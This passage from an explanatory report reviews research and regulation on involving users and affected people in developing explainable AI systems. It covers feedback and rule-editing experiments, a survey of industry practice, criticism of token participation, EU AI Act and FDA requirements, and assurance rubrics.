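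Giving workers a say in the forecasts won't resolve their complaint about extra work if following the algorithm still adds half an hour to restocking a machine. A company could have learned about the extra work by asking the workers before building anything, and might then have chosen an algorithm that changed fewer drinks at a time.

### Being told that your feedback counts

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, used a harmless deception of this kind. In their first experiment, 107 online participants checked a system that was supposed to find human faces in 90 photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around faces.

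The researchers told some participants that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. They told the rest that their answers would go to researchers for quality control. The system never changed, and it was right 80% of the time throughout.

Telling people that their feedback had been used did not significantly affect how accurate they thought the system was, how they thought it had changed, or how much they trusted it. The people who were told this mostly believed it, though not strongly. Their average agreement that the system used their feedback correctly was 4.71 out of 7.

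Correcting mistakes by hand gave people a slightly worse opinion of how the system had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because people remember errors better after spending time fixing them. They also write in their abstract that giving feedback lowered trust. They found this in an earlier study, but trust ratings did not differ significantly in the first of the new experiments.

Two further experiments used a more subjective task. The system sorted textbook passages into history or computer science, and some participants could change its list of the most relevant words. This time, giving feedback did not reduce trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group also wrongly thought the system was improving.

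This suggests that asking hospital nurses to correct obvious false alarms could lower their opinion of the alert, whereas asking them which reasons it should show might not. But the face detector never improved, so the experiment didn't test how people react when their corrections work. Nurses might well think more of the system if a fault they reported is gone a week later, and they might think less of it if the fault is still there. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people lost trust when someone asked for their input and then ignored it.

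### Rewriting the explanation

A person can influence a system more deeply by editing its explanation, if the edits also change the model. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that presents a neural network's behaviour as a tree of rules. For example, the tree might check whether a house has a high grade and then whether its living area exceeds some size. When the user rewrites a rule, the tool turns the new rules back into a network. It can also suggest better thresholds or a different order of rules, and the user decides how far its suggestions may depart from the original.

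Forty-three students used the system to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen could only read its rules, 14 could edit them, and 14 could edit them with the tool's suggestions. The researchers gave everyone background rules drawn from different data than the AI's, so that users and the AI would disagree. A clinic might face a similar mismatch if it bought a model developed on another population.

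| | Read only | Editable | Editable with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer on heart disease, with no explanation on screen | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data it came from | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data behind the users' background rules | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

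Editing made people much better at predicting what the AI would do, with similar results for incomes and house prices. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it". People learned by taking part, but those who edited the rules were predicting a model they had made more like their own thinking, while the others had to predict an unfamiliar one. The improvement therefore doesn't show that they would understand an AI they hadn't changed.

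Editing made the model more accurate on the data that the users' background rules described and less accurate on the data it had learned from. If nurses know something about their patients that the developers' data missed, their edits could be valuable. If they are wrong, the edited system will repeat their mistakes, and they may find it convincing because it agrees with them. In a preliminary study with 14 students, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic".

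Chen and colleagues did not measure whether people would choose to use the system, so their study offers only indirect evidence about acceptance. But several participants said they trusted the AI more once it followed their reasoning.

### How close is this to a role in development?

Adjusting a forecast by two points is very different from helping to design a system. The adjustment takes a few seconds and changes one case for the benefit of the person making it. A nurse on a design team works with other people for months on an alert that all her colleagues will see, and she may lose the argument about what it looks like. None of these experiments included people who had argued for something and lost, or colleagues who had to use the result. Kawaguchi's workers and the students who rewrote rules came closest to helping with design, because their knowledge went into the system itself.

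The experiments do make it more believable that influence can increase acceptance on its own. The correlations in business software could have arisen because participation produced better software, which people liked for that reason. In the experiments, the two-point adjustment brought no notable improvement, but people still preferred it.

They also suggest that involving users in development may increase acceptance less when those users already have the final say. The San Diego nurses can dismiss any alert by indicating that they don't suspect infection, which gives them more control over the outcome than Dietvorst and colleagues gave most of their participants. In Cheng and Chouldechova's experiments, people who controlled the outcome gained nothing from also having a say in the process. If hospital staff react the same way, the main reason to involve them is their knowledge. This is a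 guess based on online volunteers, and nurses who face an alert on every shift may care more about who designed it.

Nobody in these experiments was the subject of the forecast, as a loan applicant would be. Applicants can't adjust their own scores, so a say in development might be their only influence. This research doesn't show whether having that say would make them more willing to accept a decision.

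### Accepting a system that doesn't deserve it

Greater willingness to use a system is a benefit only if people do better with it than without it. In most of these experiments they did, because the researchers had supplied an algorithm that was more accurate than the participants. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people given control made smaller errors because more of them used the model, not because they forecast better themselves.

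The share-price experiment makes the arithmetic easy to follow. If a proportion *p* of people use the algorithm, the average error is

average error = p × (error with the algorithm) + (1 − p) × (error without it)

Students who relied on themselves were off by about €18.3 on average. Those who used the computer were off by €13.4, or €13.5 if they could adjust its forecasts. Raising the share of students using the computer from 44% to 69% therefore reduces the average error from about €16.1 to €15.0, even though the adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse. If the computer had been off by €23, control would have made people just as willing to use it, but the average error would have risen from about €20.4 to €21.5 and they would have lost money.

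People can also make a good forecast worse when they have control over it. In the bicycle experiment, the average error was 128 rentals for people who could only accept or reject the model's forecasts, 110 for those who could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 for those who could change them freely. The model's average error was about 80, so most people would have done better to use its forecasts unchanged. Sele and Chugunova (2024), cited by Bohlen and colleagues, report that involving a human increased the uptake of automated decisions but decreased their accuracy.

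In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its forecasts. A few may have been lucky, but others may have noticed when the model was wrong. An experienced nurse has much better grounds for overruling an algorithm than an online volunteer guessing bicycle rentals, which is a good reason not to limit her adjustments too tightly.

None of these experiments reports appropriate reliance directly. Participants usually decided once, at the start, whether to use the model, which suits a forecasting contest better than a hospital ward. A more useful experiment would let clinicians help design an alert and then test whether they caught more or fewer of its wrong predictions. They might catch more because they know its weak points, or fewer because they feel attached to it.

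Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that researchers could try giving users "the illusion of having control", since this might reduce aversion without letting anyone damage the forecasts. This might well work, but it would work equally well for a bad algorithm, and it is uncomfortably close to consulting people to legitimise decisions already made. It would also discard what users know. A nurse who turns a dial that isn't connected to anything may accept the alert more readily, but the developers will never find out that she was trying to correct a real mistake.

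## Does industry practice match what guidance and law ask for?

Companies that build AI consult mostly the people who will use or buy their products. Governments, international bodies and campaign groups recommend broader involvement in their published guidance. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares this guidance with industry practice. The researchers analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 people who work on AI, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

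### Five benefits that guidance expects

The organisations included UNESCO, the World Health Organization, Amnesty International and the White House science office. The researchers left out guidance written by companies so they could compare outside expectations with commercial practice. They sorted the reasons for involving stakeholders into five benefits, then estimated how much current practice contributes to each.

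| Expected benefit | Organisations that gave this reason (of 29) | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Affected communities share the power to decide | 26 | Very low |
| Developers understand the setting and its people | 26 | Medium, for a limited group |
| Developers foresee more of the risks | 22 | Medium, for a limited group |
| The public understands and trusts AI more | 16 | Very low |
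| Outsiders can examine and monitor systems | 15 | Low, for a limited group |

The second column measures agreement among organisations that already favour involvement, so it is not evidence that the benefits occur. Data & Society, a US research institute, writes that people trust processes "they understand and influence". That may be true, but people can also accept a bad system because they had a say in it. The estimates in the last column are the researchers' own judgement.

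Usability isn't one of the five benefits, although the second includes a better fit between a system and its setting. A company could therefore test its explanations thoroughly with users and still do little of what the guidance asks.

### What practitioners reported

The survey asked each person about one system they had worked on, which makes it harder to answer with general good intentions. The most common motives for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58%) and their concerns (52%). Usability motivated 48%, and a better fit with customers' expectations motivated 41%. Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give the people the system would affect a say. Legal requirements motivated 28%, who on average ranked them second among their reasons.

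Typical end users took part in 58% of the projects and domain experts in 23%. The general public took part in 4%, although 28% of practitioners said their system affected the public. People who are affected by a system but don't use it themselves, such as loan applicants, took part in 11%, although 32% of practitioners said their system affected such people.

Kallina and colleagues found no significant link between whether a system affected a group and whether developers involved that group, and they treat the two as independent. The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. According to the paper's percentages, three of the 37 practitioners whose system affected the public had involved the public, compared with two of the other 93. This roughly fourfold difference could be real or due to chance. Either way, 34 of the 37 did not involve the public.

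The most common ways practitioners involved outsiders were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came late, and one said it came once there was "something that we can give away or show". None had worked out a system's objective together with its users or the people it would affect. Nearly all said their own or a client's management had set the objective, though three had used outside opinion to check whether it was worth pursuing.

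Commercial motives can support usability when the user is also the customer, since people may stop paying for an app they find confusing. But 35% of the systems were for use inside a customer's organisation, where a manager typically chooses the product and other staff have to work with it. One interviewee said that all management cared about was "the fact that they're going to buy it". A hospital manager could be impressed by a demonstration of an alert that nurses later find useless.

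The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, an online panel. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers filtered for skills such as coding and added screening questions. About 78% of respondents had worked on AI for three years or less, 82% were men, and 84% lived in Europe. A quarter described themselves as researchers, some of them in universities.

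The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who favour it, so Kallina and colleagues suspect that practice elsewhere is even further from the guidance. That is plausible, but junior developers may also not know about consultations that another department held before they joined, which would make the survey's figures too low. Still, the difference between 58% for end users and 4% for the public is too large for such errors to explain easily. The survey covered AI systems in general, so it can't show whether teams that build explanations behave differently.

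### What a usability test can still change

Suppose a bank has nearly finished a credit model and invites loan officers to test it. One reason on the screen reads "employment duration: −0.12". The officers can easily get the bank to reword this, show fewer reasons or put the most important one first. They may also point out that the model penalises people who stopped work to care for a relative. To fix that, the bank would have to change its data or retrain the model. If they say a score is the wrong tool because most weak applications need a smaller loan rather than a refusal, the bank would have to start again.

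With three weeks left before launch, the bank will probably fix the wording. The explanation will then be easier to read, but the model will penalise the same applicants. The clearer wording may even make the decision seem more reasonable.

The test also discourages larger objections. The team chooses the tasks, such as finding the main reason for a score, and the officers try to complete them. A moderator can ask whether the officers would want the tool at all, but the answer is useful only if the bank has decided beforehand what would make it delay the launch.

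### The criticism of token participation

The best-known scale for judging participation is the eight-rung ladder that Sherry Arnstein described in 1969, when she wrote about citizens' role in US government programmes such as urban renewal. The lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, only look like participation. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein called them degrees of tokenism because officials can still ignore what they hear. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

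Kallina and colleagues cite research by Corbett and others that placed recent academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder and found that participants mostly had little power to decide. This agrees with Delgado and colleagues' analysis of 80 research papers. Most of the prototype tests and interviews behind explainable systems would also count as tokenism on Arnstein's ladder.

That verdict is fair as a judgment of how much power participants have, but not of how useful their involvement is. A nurse who misreads a chart in a test has no say over the system, but the test may expose a problem that can be fixed before hundreds of colleagues make the same mistake. The label fits better when a company presents such a test as giving nurses or patients control over the system.

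Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *Participation is not a design fix for machine learning* that machine learning already depends on a great deal of participation that people don't recognise, such as labelling images to prove to a website that they are human. They object that companies may take people's work and knowledge, give little back, and use the fact that people took part to make a product look ethical. They call this "participation-washing". Holding a workshop won't correct an unfair system if the company profits from the unfairness.

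In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They point out that projects use participation for different purposes, from improving a model's accuracy to letting a community explore what it wants. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that gathered Māori-language recordings from its community and kept control of the data. They also warn that participation can't replace democratic government and that powerful organisations can co-opt it.

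These criticisms are mainly about justice, and none of them depends on whether participation makes explanations easier to use. A company therefore can't answer them with better usability scores. Usability tests still matter, even though they don't redistribute power, because nurses have to work with the alert in the meantime.

### Why companies hold back

Cost and time are the most obvious obstacles. Kallina and colleagues describe interviews by Groves and others with AI practitioners who knew good methods for involving the public but had rarely seen their employers use them, often because of the time and money required. For example, six two-hour workshops with ten nurses take 120 hours of nursing time, or about three weeks of one full-time job, and the facilitator's fee is extra. The workshops cost far less than a failed alert, but the ward loses the hours immediately, and most of the benefit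 comes later and goes to the vendor.

Confidentiality is another problem. A company may not want competitors to see an unreleased product, and a bank may worry that applicants will game a model if they know which factors it uses. Confidentiality agreements can cover a small group, such as ten nurses, but not a consultation with the general public.

The experts whose opinions would help most are often the hardest to get, because hospitals need their senior specialists to treat patients. A team may end up asking the same few enthusiasts every time, until those enthusiasts know the system too well to notice what confuses everyone else.

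People also want incompatible things, as the physicians and nurses in the ventilator project did. A vendor that sells to 50 hospitals can't give each of them a veto, and whoever is legally responsible for a product has to be able to refuse an unsafe request. These are good reasons to limit what participants decide, but they don't justify letting participants overestimate their influence.

Some of the obstacles in Kallina and colleagues' interviews are harder to defend. Eight of the ten interviewees said that findings from stakeholders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said the same of what managers or colleagues already believed. One technical employee of a large software company described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". This employee had also reported serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said that managers cared only about the possible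 damage to the company's reputation. Several of the paper's other damning quotations come from the same person, so the quotations are better evidence of what can happen in one company than of how often it happens.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act separates providers, who develop or supply an AI system, from deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring, CV sorting and exam marking as examples.

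Two of the duties on providers are especially relevant to explanations. Article 13 requires them to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover each system's accuracy and limits. Article 14 comes close to making appropriate reliance a legal requirement. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and overrule or stop it.

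Neither article requires providers to involve users in the design. A provider could try to prove with documents alone that loan officers can interpret a score, though it would struggle to do so without watching a loan officer try.

The Act encourages participation without requiring it. Article 95 lists "the promotion of stakeholders' participation" among the possible aims of voluntary codes of conduct (text from the Future of Life Institute). Recital 165 suggests involving groups such as trade unions, consumer organisations and researchers "on a voluntary basis" (text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Kallina and colleagues quote the passage about participation as an example of the Act's general requirements, which makes it sound more binding than it is.

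Most of the binding duties don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates below come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Provision | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
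| Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI | Binding | 2 August 2026 |
| Information for deployers and human oversight, for listed uses such as credit scoring | Binding | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Binding | 2 August 2028 |
| Stakeholder participation in design | Voluntary | No deadline |

In December 2026, a European bank won't breach Article 13 or 14 by using a credit model that its staff can't interpret, though other laws may apply. A sepsis alert would probably fall under the 2028 date, because software that helps diagnose patients is normally a medical device. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the oversight duties for the listed uses are otherwise unchanged.

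Providers also lack detailed instructions for meeting these duties. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act, but by October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared. The others were still in development.

The amendment weakened one duty that already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Explanations written for trained readers may therefore reach people with very little training.

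The Act as adopted in 2024 gives affected people some rights to information. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before subjecting the workers to a high-risk system at work. People significantly affected by a decision based on such a system, such as loan applicants, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Both provisions are on the "informing" rung of Arnstein's ladder, since they give people no say in what the system does or how the explanation looks.

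Data protection law comes slightly closer to requiring consultation. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that plans a risky use of personal data must assess its impact and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. A company can avoid this by arguing that consultation is not appropriate or that it would harm commercial interests, which the article also protects.

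Kallina and colleagues propose that the law require an assessment at the start of development, in which a company reports how it agreed on a system's objective with the communities the system will affect. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment comes much later, when certain deployers are about to use a finished system.

However, a vague duty to involve stakeholders might achieve little. In the survey, 59% of practitioners in regulated industries had involved their legal team, compared with 29% in other industries, a difference clearly larger than chance would explain. For affected people who weren't users, the figures were 17% and 5%, which is encouraging, but only 13 projects in all had involved them. Companies required to involve "stakeholders" may simply ask their lawyers, so a rule would need to name the people it is meant to help.

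### A regulator that asks for user tests

Some regulators already ask for tests with users. The US Food and Drug Administration, in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), recommends that manufacturers watch people perform the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It suggests testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, normally not the manufacturer's own employees. If a label would mislead 10% of nurses, there is about a 79% chance that it would mislead at least one in a group of 15. For a group of four, the number of nurses in the ventilator project, the chance is 34%.

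For an AI alert, the test tasks should include some wrong predictions, but the guidance covers devices in general, so manufacturers have to think of this themselves. The final test is a sound check on whether the product is safe to use, but it takes place on a finished design, when users can do little to change the product's purpose. ISO 9241-210 calls for involving users earlier, but it is voluntary.

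### Grading a company's engagement

An outside assessor could check whether a company involved people early enough. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, modelled on business accounting. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to affected people, collects documents, and grades each stage of development on a rubric that includes a row for stakeholder engagement.

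| Grade | What the team has done |
|---|---|
| Lagging | Engaged none of the relevant stakeholders |
| Basic | Engaged some of them and used some of their feedback |
| Intermediate | Engaged most of them, used most of their useful and valid feedback, and gave most of them a way to comment later |
| Industry-leading | Engaged representatives of every relevant group in agreed roles, and gave all of them an easy way to comment later |

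The San Diego sepsis project would probably rate as basic or intermediate, since its team worked closely with nurses and physicians but mentioned no role for patients. The rubric usefully grades engagement separately for choosing the problem and for preparing the data, so a team can't make up for ignoring nurses at the start with an excellent usability test at the end.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, one of which was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company. The intended users had too little say in whether to build it, and a designer admitted to "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was unpopular in testing and was never deployed. Another employee said the company had built it out of eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI. An assessment at the start might have saved the company the expense, but this one came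 after the tool had been abandoned.

The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including three end users, but nobody who needed housing. One end user doubted that such people would understand the interview questions. That is a serious weakness in a method meant to include affected people, though it should be possible to rewrite the questions.

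The rubric's wording also allows generous marking. If the developers decide which feedback was "useful and valid", they can discard whatever is inconvenient. A high grade shows that a team listened but doesn't prove that its explanations work. Kim and colleagues don't claim that a better process causes better results, and say that showing this would take a long randomised study.

Companies may not want the assessment. One of the six experts the researchers consulted couldn't "fathom" any past employer submitting to it. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers sponsors the research centre that funded the work, and accounting firms could earn money from such assessments. This is a reason to want independent tests of the method, though not to reject it.

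### Pay, decision rights and a written record

Critics and researchers have proposed several remedies that companies could adopt without waiting for a law. The simplest is to pay participants and give employees time during their normal hours to take part. Otherwise, only people who can afford to attend will come. Payment shouldn't depend on what participants say. Employers may also need to arrange cover, as when a hospital releases a nurse for a workshop and has to find someone to take the shift.

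Teams can address the complaint about false promises by agreeing on who makes each decision. Kim and colleagues use a responsibility matrix, or RACI, a common project management tool. For each stage, it lists who does the work (responsible), who answers for the result (accountable), whose opinion the team must seek (consulted) and who is only told about it (informed). A hospital could make nurses accountable for the wording of an alert, and a clinical safety officer accountable for its threshold after consulting nurses and patients. Patients listed as "consulted" at every stage have no more power than before, but they can at least see this before they agree to take part.

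A written record shows participants what happened to their suggestions. Kim and colleagues' rubric also grades whether a team documents its decisions at each stage. The record for a hypothetical sepsis alert might look like this.

| Request | Decision | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses want to see how old each reading is | Accepted | The system already stores the time | Test with nurses new to the project |
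| Doctors want exact rules | Refused for now | The chosen model can supply only approximate ones | Reconsider before the next retraining |
| Patients' representatives want fewer missed cases | Partly accepted | A much lower threshold would double the false alarms | Try a slightly lower one for a month |

Such a record takes little effort to keep, and it discourages a team from quietly dropping a difficult request. It also helps new staff learn about earlier decisions. In both of Kim and colleagues' trials, people had left and taken that knowledge with them. If the record shows after a year that the team accepted nearly every request about wording and refused nearly every request about the model, the hospital is probably asking people too late.
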